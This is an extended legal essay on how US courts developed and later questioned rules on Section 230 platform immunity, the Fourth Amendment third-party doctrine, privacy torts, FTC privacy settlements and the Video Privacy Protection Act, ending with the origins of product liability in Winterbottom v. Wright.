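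Other courts adopted the *Zeran* reading of Section 230 one by one. The first case was *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), in which a White House aide sued over a false report that he had abused his wife. AOL had paid the gossip columnist responsible and promoted his work. The trial judge wrote that on a clean slate he would have agreed with the aide, but that Congress had made a different choice. The Tenth Circuit followed in 2000. In 2001 Florida's highest court extended the reasoning from defamation to negligence, in a suit over child pornography marketed in AOL chat rooms. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)* also lists 2003 rulings by the Third and Ninth Circuits that adopted the reading.

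AOL was a defendant in all of these cases except the Ninth Circuit's. It was a repeat player in Galanter's sense, and it had an appellate opinion in its favour from the start.

Once an appeals court had adopted the 1997 reading of Section 230, lawyers in its circuit had little reason to take on a claim they expected to lose. *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (Ballon, 2017) notes that the Ninth Circuit's twelfth opinion on the statute affirmed the dismissal of a defamation claim against Facebook in barely a sentence.

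Some judges questioned the broad immunity that courts had read into Section 230. In 2003 Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit pointed out that Congress had titled the provision as protection for "Good Samaritan" screening, an odd title if its main effect was to let services do nothing, but he did not need to settle the point. A California appeals court held in 2004 that distributors could still be liable. The state's highest court reversed that decision two years later, finding some consequences of broad immunity disturbing but saying that any change was up to Congress. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court also considered the argument for distributor liability, and declined to put Texas courts at odds with the overwhelming federal precedent.

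Later judges could read Wilkinson's reasons, as Talley's objection to cascades would suggest, and several saw problems with them. But by then the agreement among courts had become a reason in itself to follow him. That reason had some merit, because uniform rules help a company that runs one website for fifty states. Wilkinson's reading of "publisher" is also plausible, so some of these courts would probably have reached it without him.

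### Whether Congress meant to protect distributors

The main argument against *Zeran* dates from 1998. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, subtitled "Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong", notes that Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont*, in which Ain had expressly distinguished publishers from distributors. It argues that Congress therefore probably used "publisher" in his narrower sense, and that distributor liability would have furthered the policy of encouraging services to screen content.

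Justice Clarence Thomas made a fuller version of the argument in 2020, in a statement attached to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*. He noted that Congress had made it a crime, elsewhere in the same act, to knowingly display certain material to children, so it did not seem to oppose liability based on knowledge. He also argued that if the first clause protects every decision to withdraw content, the second clause, on good-faith removal, is nearly redundant.

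That last point seems the hardest for defenders of *Zeran* to answer. Wilkinson's best reply is still that defamation law applies the word "publisher" to a distributor who ignores a complaint, but a legislator who had just read *Stratton Oakmont* might not have used the word that way.

In an essay for the ruling's twentieth anniversary, the law professor Olivier Sylvain called the decision a "cyberlibertarian hack" of the statute and said the hack had run its course, according to Fordham Law News' *AOL v. Zeran* (2017).

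Defenders reply that Congress has had many chances to object. In 2002 a House committee, reporting on a bill to create an internet domain for children, wrote that courts had interpreted Section 230 correctly, citing *Zeran* and the Florida case as examples. This is better evidence than the failed bills Justice Kagan relied on in *Kimble*, because the committee explicitly approved of the rulings. But it was one committee, writing six years after a different Congress passed Section 230.

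They also point to what the rule allowed companies to build. In an essay on *Zeran v. AOL*, Zittrain (2018) contrasts online platforms with the *New York Times*, which could be sued over a defamatory letter to the editor. Platforms could moderate as much or as little as they liked without that risk, so a site could publish millions of strangers' comments or reviews before anyone had read them.

The critics' reading would have allowed most of this too, because it creates no duty until someone complains. The European Union has taken this approach since a 2000 directive, under which a host loses its protection if it knows of illegal content and does not act quickly. The same American platforms operate there, but they developed under American law, so their presence does not show that they could have started under the European rule.

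### One amendment and a question left open

Congress has narrowed Section 230 substantially only once. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the statute protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a suit by women whom traffickers had sold through the site when they were minors. Congress responded in April 2018 with the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which allows some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking despite Section 230. It also made it a federal crime to run a website to promote prostitution.

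The FBI had seized Backpage under existing law a few days before the president signed the bill. According to Congress's auditors, federal prosecutors charged the new crime only once in the next three years. FOSTA is another statute written around one notorious case, and it left *Zeran*'s general rule untouched. Berg (2025), in *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*, reports that despite FOSTA's exception, the Ninth Circuit shielded X from a claim that it had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, although it let two other claims proceed.

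The Supreme Court first took up the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), 27 years after the law was passed. Islamic State attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. At the hearing, Justice Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet" and wondered whether the matter was one for Congress. The Court later ruled in another case that similar claims failed under the anti-terrorism statute, and on the same day it sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230.

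### When the platform chooses what to show

The *Gonzalez* family's question matters because platforms have changed since 1997. AOL's users went to a bulletin board and read what was there, while a modern feed picks the next item for each person.

Most appeals courts have treated algorithmic recommendation as an editorial function. The Second Circuit did so in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). In 2025 the Fourth Circuit relied on *Zeran* to dismiss a suit claiming that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The plaintiff was the daughter of a pastor killed in the attack.

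The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had put in her feed. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about state regulation of social media, that a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect because it covers only information provided by someone else. The court had followed *Zeran* in a 2003 case, but it said that case did not control because it had not involved recommendations.

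*Anderson* has not persuaded many other courts. In July 2025 a New York appeals court held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect recommendation algorithms, as Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) explains. If both apply, a platform is protected whether a recommendation counts as its own speech or as the publication of someone else's.

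Cernavskis (2026) criticises appeals courts for treating platforms as publishers too broadly and ignoring differences among algorithms. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief from a free speech organisation at Columbia University, takes an intermediate position that would protect recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to what makes the content illegal.

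### Suing over the design instead of the post

Other plaintiffs stopped arguing about the word "publisher" and turned to product liability law, which can make a company pay for a dangerous design. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat, which had a filter that recorded a user's speed on a photo, and many users believed the app rewarded anyone who passed 100. Two of the families brought a product liability claim.

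The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over the design of Snapchat's speed filter in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). For each claim, the court asks what duty the company allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring or removing what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product by taking out the filter, without monitoring or removing any user's messages. This result did not require overruling *Zeran*, whose facts involved no such feature.

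Lawyers then applied the idea to whole platforms. Thousands of lawsuits now claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and other companies designed their services to be addictive to young people. The features at issue differ in how closely they relate to publishing. A company could check users' ages or make parental controls harder to bypass without reading any posts, but telling it to stop amplifying harmful posts is much closer to telling it what to publish.

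In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for harm to her mental health (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

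The argument has some force, because few people would scroll for hours through an empty feed. But it would protect nearly any feature of a service that carries user posts, which is more than *Zeran* decided. Massachusetts' highest court rejected a similar defence in April 2026, holding that the state's claims against Instagram concern how the platform works and not the content it publishes, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

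### A defence, not an immunity from suit

One trial judge in California is hearing the federal addiction cases, which number more than 3,000 according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). She ruled that Section 230 barred some of the design claims and let others go ahead, and Meta immediately appealed.

Normally a company that loses a motion to dismiss cannot appeal until the case is over. Courts make an exception for a few kinds of order, including some that deny immunity from suit, because an appeal after trial would come too late to protect a right not to face trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it this kind of right, citing the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

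The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* on August 10, 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The sentence Meta relied on only preempts state law. It was not in the original House bill, and the conference committee that added it described its changes as "minor modifications". Nguyen thought it would be surprising if a minor modification had created a right never to face trial. When Congress wants to grant that right, as it did for some antitrust defendants, it does so explicitly.

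Meta also pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had used the phrase "immunity from suit" about Section 230. Nguyen agreed that the court had used the word immunity "somewhat loosely". But none of those opinions had decided whether a company could appeal early, so none was binding on the question. The word "immunity" came from Wilkinson and does not appear in the clause he was interpreting, and courts had repeated it for 29 years without having to decide exactly what it meant.

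The court did not decide whether Section 230 bars the design claims. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the plaintiffs, still calls the ruling a blow to the companies, because they must now wait until the case ends to appeal. The EFF, a digital rights group on the other side of the debate, expects services to take down lawful speech in response to baseless threats, or to stop hosting speech, because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

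This is a bigger risk for small sites than for Meta. But a trial judge can still dismiss a weak claim at the start, and can sometimes allow an early appeal. Only the Tenth Circuit had directly decided the question before, and it reached the same answer in 2016.

### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several online companies, alleging that their platforms had addicted the gunman by design and fed him racist conspiracy theories. A trial judge let the cases proceed, but an appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two in its 2025 ruling on algorithms.

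On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes an unsigned majority opinion of six paragraphs with few citations. The majority rejected the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the complaints never specified what was addictive about those services. It rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation rather than Section 230, holding that the shooter's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" between the design of the platforms and the deaths.

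A footnote limits this conclusion to the unusual facts of the case, in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the shooter, who then harmed the plaintiffs. The three dissenters would have let the case go forward. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that they cited the shooter's diary, where he called himself an online "addict". Judge Caitlin Halligan provided the fourth vote for dismissal but agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the theory.

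This is close to Schauer's advice to decide early cases on narrow grounds and give few reasons. Goldman, a law professor, comments that the opinion was not written to set a precedent. The drawback is that people with other cases learn little from it.

Halligan went further in a concurrence. New York had adopted *Zeran*'s "traditional editorial functions" test in 2011, in a case about comments on a property blog. She wrote that the test "does little to answer" whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as an editorial function. Her concurrence does not bind other judges, and a company facing an ordinary addiction suit in New York still does not know whether Section 230 will protect it.

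## Privacy: narrow rulings, dated statutes and settlements that work like precedent

The judges who followed *Zeran* mostly had a choice, but judges have had less choice about the government's access to personal records, because the U.S. Supreme Court set that rule itself and based it on the Constitution. The rule came from two small criminal cases in the 1970s, and other judges later applied it to the phone records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The rules on what companies may do with personal data came from less formal sources, including a law professor's article and a long series of settlements.

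### A distillery and a robber's telephone

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only on good evidence that a search will turn up proof of a crime. But the amendment does not apply if their conduct was not a "search". To decide whether it was, courts since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, have mainly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

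In January 1973 a warehouse in Georgia caught fire, and firefighters and sheriff's officers found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Two weeks later Treasury agents took subpoenas to two banks used by Mitch Miller, who rented the building. A subpoena is an order to produce evidence and does not need a judge's approval in advance. A 1970 statute required banks to keep records such as cheques, deposit slips and statements, and the two banks let the agents copy Miller's without telling him.

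In *United States v. Miller* (1976), seven Supreme Court justices ruled against Miller, reasoning that his bank records belonged to the banks and that he had shown their contents to bank employees in the ordinary course of business. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass information to the government, even if he trusted the bank to use it only for a limited purpose. In a footnote, Powell added that the agents had used narrow subpoenas and that the case did not involve a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs.

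The second case began in March 1976, when a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then phoned her with threats. The police saw a man matching his description driving the car she had reported, and traced the number plate to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from Smith's home, using a device called a pen register. The same day, the device recorded a call to McDonough.

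In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), five Supreme Court justices held that using the pen register was not a search. Justice Harry Blackmun noted how little the device revealed, since it could not show who was speaking or even whether anyone had answered. He could have rested the decision on that, but he also gave a much broader reason, that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in information "he voluntarily turns over to third parties".

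Blackmun saw the automatic switch as the modern counterpart of a human operator, and Smith had conceded that he would have no claim if an operator had connected his call. Blackmun also wanted to avoid a "crazy quilt" in which a caller's rights depended on which calls the phone company chose to itemise on its bills. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that people don't really accept a risk if they can avoid it only by giving up the telephone. Justice Potter Stewart added that a list of the numbers someone calls could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life".

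Lawyers call the rule from these cases the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* describes it as removing constitutional protection from utility records, education records, and records of the websites people visit and the people they email. Congress softened both rulings with statutes. From 1978 federal agencies generally had to notify customers before obtaining their bank records. From 1986 the police needed a court order for a pen register, though a judge must grant one if a prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant.

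### From one suspect's calls to everyone's

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency call records in bulk. Its judges renewed the programme about every 90 days, dozens of times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked one of the orders.

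Judge Claire Eagan explained the legal basis that August in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013). She acknowledged that *Smith* had concerned one suspect, while the government now wanted everyone's records without specifying any numbers. But she reasoned that Fourth Amendment rights belong to individuals, so if one caller has no protected interest in the numbers he dials, grouping many callers together cannot create one. *Smith* therefore "compels the conclusion", she wrote, that the amendment did not bar the collection.

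Stewart answered this argument in 1979 by pointing out that a collection of call records can reveal things that no single record does. The argument would be hard to answer if the only issue were whether each record is private. Powell's footnote about wide-ranging inquiries also gave Eagan a way to distinguish the 1970s cases, but she cited *Miller* without discussing the footnote. But the court heard only the government's side, so no opposing lawyer was there to press the point.

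A second judge on the court, Mary McLaughlin, agreed in October 2013. She wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-158 Memorandum and Primary Order* (2013) that the Supreme Court might some day revisit the principle, "but that day has not arrived". That was an orthodox position for a judge who cannot overrule the Supreme Court, but it did not settle whether *Smith* applied to the programme. In December Richard Leon, a trial judge in Washington, found that it did not. He looked to the facts of *Smith*, whereas Eagan had treated Blackmun's broad reason as its holding. Leon ruled that the programme was probably unconstitutional and ordered the government to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records, but suspended his order during the appeal, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* recounts.

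The Supreme Court never resolved this disagreement, and the programme ended by statute. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had not authorised bulk collection. The provision that the government relied on was due to expire on June 1 under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Members of Congress who wanted to keep the government's other powers under the provision had to pass a bill, and the one they passed on June 2 banned bulk collection of phone records. The ruling and the leak mattered too, but the deadline meant that opponents of reform could not keep the programme by blocking legislation.

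### The 180-day rule for stored email

Congress set no such deadline for its rules on email. The provisions on stored messages in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 are usually called the Stored Communications Act. One of them, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires a warrant for an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, the government could use a subpoena instead if it notified the customer, and it could often delay that notice.

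The six-month line made some sense in 1986. *The Next Generation Privacy Act* (Kerr, 2013) explains that Congress designed the 1986 Act for networks with high storage costs. People downloaded their mail and providers had little reason to keep copies, so a message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. Within twenty years, free email services were keeping everything, and an old personal letter in an online mailbox had less protection than a day-old advertisement.

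The case that undid the rule concerned Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal pills for "male enhancement". Fraud investigators obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers can reasonably expect their stored emails to stay private, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read them without a warrant. *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production of All Stored Electronic Communications* (Lee and Marsh, 2011) describes the ruling's effect on the 180-day line. The court distinguished *Miller* because a bank uses a customer's cheques in its own business, whereas an email provider only carries messages meant for someone else. The ruling did little for Warshak, because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith and the prosecution could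 therefore keep the evidence.

Although *Warshak* is binding in only four states, Google and other large providers began requiring warrants nationwide, and in 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress there was no principled basis for the 180-day line. The House voted 419 to 0 to remove it in 2016, but the bill died in the Senate. McCutcheon (2024) counts a decade of failed reform efforts. The rule does little harm now, but only because of one appeals court, some company policies and the restraint of prosecutors, and anyone who reads the statute will misunderstand current practice.

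The same Act's general terms have aged better. Courts have applied them to private Facebook messages and YouTube videos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, though neither existed in 1986. But judges could not reinterpret "one hundred and eighty days", so a court that thought the number indefensible had to find it unconstitutional.

### Phone location and the retreat from the 1970s rule

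The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company. They used a court order under the 1986 Act, which takes less evidence to get than a warrant. Five justices held that obtaining the records was a search.

Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Smith* and *Miller* rather than overruling them, because a record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of phone numbers and people do not meaningfully choose to share it. A phone produces location records whenever it is on, and modern life is hard without one. Marshall had made much the same argument about ordinary telephones 39 years earlier.

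Roberts called the *Carpenter* decision narrow and left open whether the police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant. *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity* (Burdette, 2026) reports that courts have since cited the decision more than two thousand times as they work out what remains of the older rule.

The Supreme Court returned to the question of shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, apparently while talking on a phone. With no suspect, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. The data came from Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users.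 The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google gave them the three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

A Fourth Circuit panel held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. The full court reheard the case, split 7 to 7 on that question, and affirmed his conviction in one sentence.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal little, but Justice Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can reveal a lot, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required an intrusion to go too far before it applies. The government also pointed out that users had to turn Location History on. Kagan noted that Google prompted them repeatedly and told Android users that their phones would not "work correctly"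 without it. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or storing a photo, and she saw no workable way to make constitutional rights depend on how many people use a feature.

To reach that conclusion, Kagan had to distinguish *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Court had let the police follow a car with a radio beeper and no warrant. This was easy because the justices in *Knotts* had limited their holding to that crude technology and said that "different constitutional principles" might apply to more sweeping surveillance. The Court has now relied on that reservation in case after case. *Smith* had no comparable warning, and judges applied its reasoning to technology that Blackmun never considered. But reservations also create uncertainty, and *Carpenter*'s left the police and lower courts without an answer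 for eight years.

*Chatrie* also shows how late a correction can come. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, so it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that "not one iota" of the opinion would affect the outcome, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith. He is probably right about Chatrie. But many other apps still collect location data, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the Starbucks app as an example of where the police might turn next.

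The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid or how much of the third-party doctrine survives. Fifty years after *Miller*, judges are still deciding how the doctrine applies one kind of record at a time. *Miller* still governs bank records. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in ordinary Google searches. Fallon cites the ruling to show how aggressively some courts still apply the doctrine. It is doubtful that *Kurtz* is consistent with *Chatrie*, since search histories can reveal as much as a map of someone's movements.

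### How four torts became the law of privacy

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a person whose privacy a company or neighbour invades has to rely on tort law, the part of the common law that compensates people for wrongs. The idea of a privacy tort comes largely from an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, and the states took it up unevenly. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its posters without asking. The legislature responded the next year with a statute against using someone's name or picture for advertising or trade. New York courts have treated that statute as the limit of the right ever since, even though it was written to correct one bad ruling. Georgia's highest court accepted a broader right in 1905.

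By 1960 American courts had decided more than 300 privacy cases with little order to them. William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar, sorted them into four torts in his article *Privacy*. The American Law Institute adopted his scheme in the second edition of its Restatement of torts, a summary of judge-made law that is not itself law but that courts often adopt. Prosser was the edition's principal drafter for most of the project, and the privacy provisions appeared in 1977. Most states now use the four torts. The table shows why each is a poor fit for a company that sells data about its customers.

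| Tort | What the plaintiff must show | Difficulty when a company sells customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A highly offensive intrusion into private affairs | The customer usually gave the company the data |
| Public disclosure of private facts | Wide publicity for private facts, highly offensive and of no public concern | The data go to a few buyers, not to the public |
| False light | Wide publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression | The data are often accurate, and nobody publishes them |
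| Appropriation | Use of a name or likeness for the defendant's benefit | One name on a long list is worth very little |

An Illinois appeals court faced this problem in *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995). The company had sorted its cardholders by spending habits and rented lists of them to merchants. The court found no intrusion, because cardholders had voluntarily given the company the information by using the card, and no appropriation, because a single name had little value until the company put it on a list. The reasoning on intrusion closely resembles that in *Miller*, although *Dwyer* involved neither the Fourth Amendment nor the police.

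Neil Richards and Daniel Solove argued in *Prosser's Privacy Law: A Mixed Legacy* (2010) that Prosser gave privacy law order and respectability but also limited its growth. Courts stopped creating new privacy claims and asked only whether the facts fitted one of his four categories. He also left out breach of confidence, a claim against someone who misuses information received in trust, even if it is never made public. English courts, which had no such list, developed confidence into a general protection for private information.

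Richards and Solove's comparison with England has a weakness, because the Human Rights Act 1998 pushed English judges in that direction. Prosser's categories have also proved less rigid than *Dwyer* suggests. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit allowed an intrusion claim by Facebook users who said the company had tracked them on other websites after they logged out, partly because of what Facebook had led them to expect. But this took sixty years, and the court stretched an old category to do it. Richards and Solove are probably right that lawyers who learn a list of categories are less likely to argue for anything else, though without the list some states might have recognised no privacy claims at all.

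### Settlements as a kind of common law

Congress has never passed a general statute on what companies may do with personal data. The main federal regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company acts deceptively if it breaks its own privacy policy. A practice is "unfair" if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

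Companies that the commission accuses nearly always settle. They admit nothing and accept an order that typically lasts 20 years, and the commission publishes its complaint and the order. Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these documents work much like precedents. Lawyers study them to advise other clients, and the commission tries to keep new cases consistent with old ones. By their account, the commission began by holding companies to their own promises and slowly built more general standards, for example on data security.

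Unlike precedent, a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and no judge has tested the theory behind it. In 2015, in a case about card details stolen from customers of the hotel company Wyndham, the Third Circuit upheld the commission's authority over data security but agreed with Wyndham that earlier settlements were of little use in working out what the law required. A doubtful term can also survive for years because every defendant finds it cheaper to accept than to contest. For more than a decade the commission's settlements ordered companies to maintain a "reasonable" security programme. LabMD, a small medical laboratory, fought such an order instead of signing, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw it out as too vague to enforce. The commission then began to write more specific orders.

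Solow-Niederman extends the comparison with common law in *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*. She argues that if the FTC makes law case by case, it also inherits the weakness of that method: each step has to build on the last, so some policy options become unavailable. Her example is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete algorithms or models that a company built with wrongly obtained data. The order can rest on the same old theory of what the company did wrong, even though it looks like a radical new remedy for machine learning.

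In 2021 the commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had told users its app would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users this was untrue. Everalbum had also used their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The commission ordered it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. The penalty was severe, but the offence was deception. The commission would have found it much harder to act against a company that disclosed the same practice in its privacy policy, even if few people read the policy.

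Solow-Niederman argues that the commission's power over unfair practices has more room to grow than its power over deceptive ones. The deception cases are numerous and consistent, which gives them legitimacy but may also have locked them in. Politics held back the unfairness power, so it has fewer precedents. The commission's 2023 case against Rite Aid fits this argument. The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The commission treated this as unfair regardless of what the company had told its customers, and made it delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. But the unfairness power depends on who runs the commission, so it can shrink as quickly as it grows.

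Working case by case explains only part of this. The commission also has only the powers Congress gave it, and Congress could open the closed options at once by passing a statute. The European Union passed a general data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with a regulation that has applied since 2018. The regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data at all, so disclosing a practice is not enough to make it lawful.

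### A video rental law on the modern web

When Congress did legislate on consumer privacy, it often dealt with one industry at a time. After President Reagan nominated Robert Bork, a federal appeals judge, to the Supreme Court in 1987, a video shop clerk gave a *Washington City Paper* reporter a list of 146 films Bork had rented, and the paper published a story about them. The list played no part in the Senate's rejection of Bork, according to *Does a video store privacy law apply online?* (Mark, 2026). But it alarmed members of Congress, who had rental histories of their own, and they passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988.

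The Act is as narrow as Schauer and Zeckhauser would expect of a statute written after one event. It protects records of the films people watch, but not of the books they buy or the articles they read. An early version of the bill also covered library records, but Congress dropped them.

The Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) was written about video rental, but its wording is broader. It bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing personal information about a "consumer", and each violation can cost $2,500. The definitions, some of which DLA Piper's *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA* sets out, also cover businesses that deliver "similar audio visual materials" and anyone who is a "subscriber of goods or services" from one. This general wording kept the law relevant after the rental shops closed. In 2013, after lobbying by Netflix, Congress amended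 the Act so that customers could agree online to share what they watched, but it left the reference to video tape in place.

Many websites now have both video and a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that tells an advertising company such as Facebook who is looking at the page. For about five years, plaintiffs' lawyers have brought class actions claiming that this violates the 1988 Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA). ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026) lists the usual points of dispute as which businesses the Act covers, which data count as personal and who is a consumer.

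The last of these has reached the Supreme Court in *Salazar v. Paramount Global*. In 2022 Michael Salazar signed up for the newsletter of 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) recounts his claim that Paramount sent his viewing history to Facebook without his consent. The Sixth Circuit dismissed the claim because he had subscribed to a newsletter, not to videos. The D.C. Circuit reads the Act the same way, but other appeals courts do not. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* sets out the question before the justices, which is whether "goods or services" covers everything a video provider offers or only its audiovisual products.

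Salazar has the stronger textual argument, because the definition refers to "goods or services" without limiting them to video. Paramount's best argument is about consequences. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reports that critics of the lawsuits see the Act as a relic that lawyers are exploiting in ways Congress could not have foreseen, harming the advertising that pays for free websites. At the hearing on October 14, 2026, Justice Kagan called the language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could ask for consent or stop selling the information. Justice Alito asked why so many trial judges had dismissed such claims.

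After the hearing, *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory* (Ford, 2026) predicted that Salazar would win, while Balls & Strikes, a publication critical of the Court's conservatives, stressed their hostility to his reading. Both accounts could be right if the conservative justices split.

The Court has not yet ruled. If Salazar wins, a law about video shops will restrict advertising on any site that mixes video with a newsletter, while a site with only text can keep sharing what its readers look at. If Paramount wins, people who watch free videos online will mostly lose the Act's protection. The Court is especially reluctant to overturn its interpretations of statutes, so any correction to either reading would most likely have to come from Congress, which has changed the Act's substance only once in 38 years.

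## Product liability: judge-made change in the United States, a directive in Europe

Judges can be as slow as Congress to correct an old rule. In 1842 an English court decided a case about a broken mail coach, and for decades courts in England and America cited it to stop injured people from suing careless manufacturers. An American court rejected that rule in 1916. Other judges then developed the modern law of product liability, which decides who pays when a product injures someone. Europe reached a similar result through a directive, and has now rewritten it to cover software.

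### A broken mail coach

Winterbottom drove a mail coach. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to provide the coach and keep it in safe repair, and a different firm employed Winterbottom. The coach broke down and left him lame, so he sued Wright for neglecting the repairs.

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer in London ruled against Winterbottom, an injured coach driver, because Wright had promised only the Postmaster-General that he would keep the coach in repair. Lord Abinger, the senior judge, feared that otherwise every passenger, and even a passer-by hurt by an overturning coach, could sue. Baron Rolfe admitted that the result was harsh but warned that hard cases tend to make bad law. Schauer's title, "Do Cases Make Bad Law?", plays on this saying. The judges did not let sympathy for Winterbottom decide the case, but their rule still fitted later disputes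 badly.

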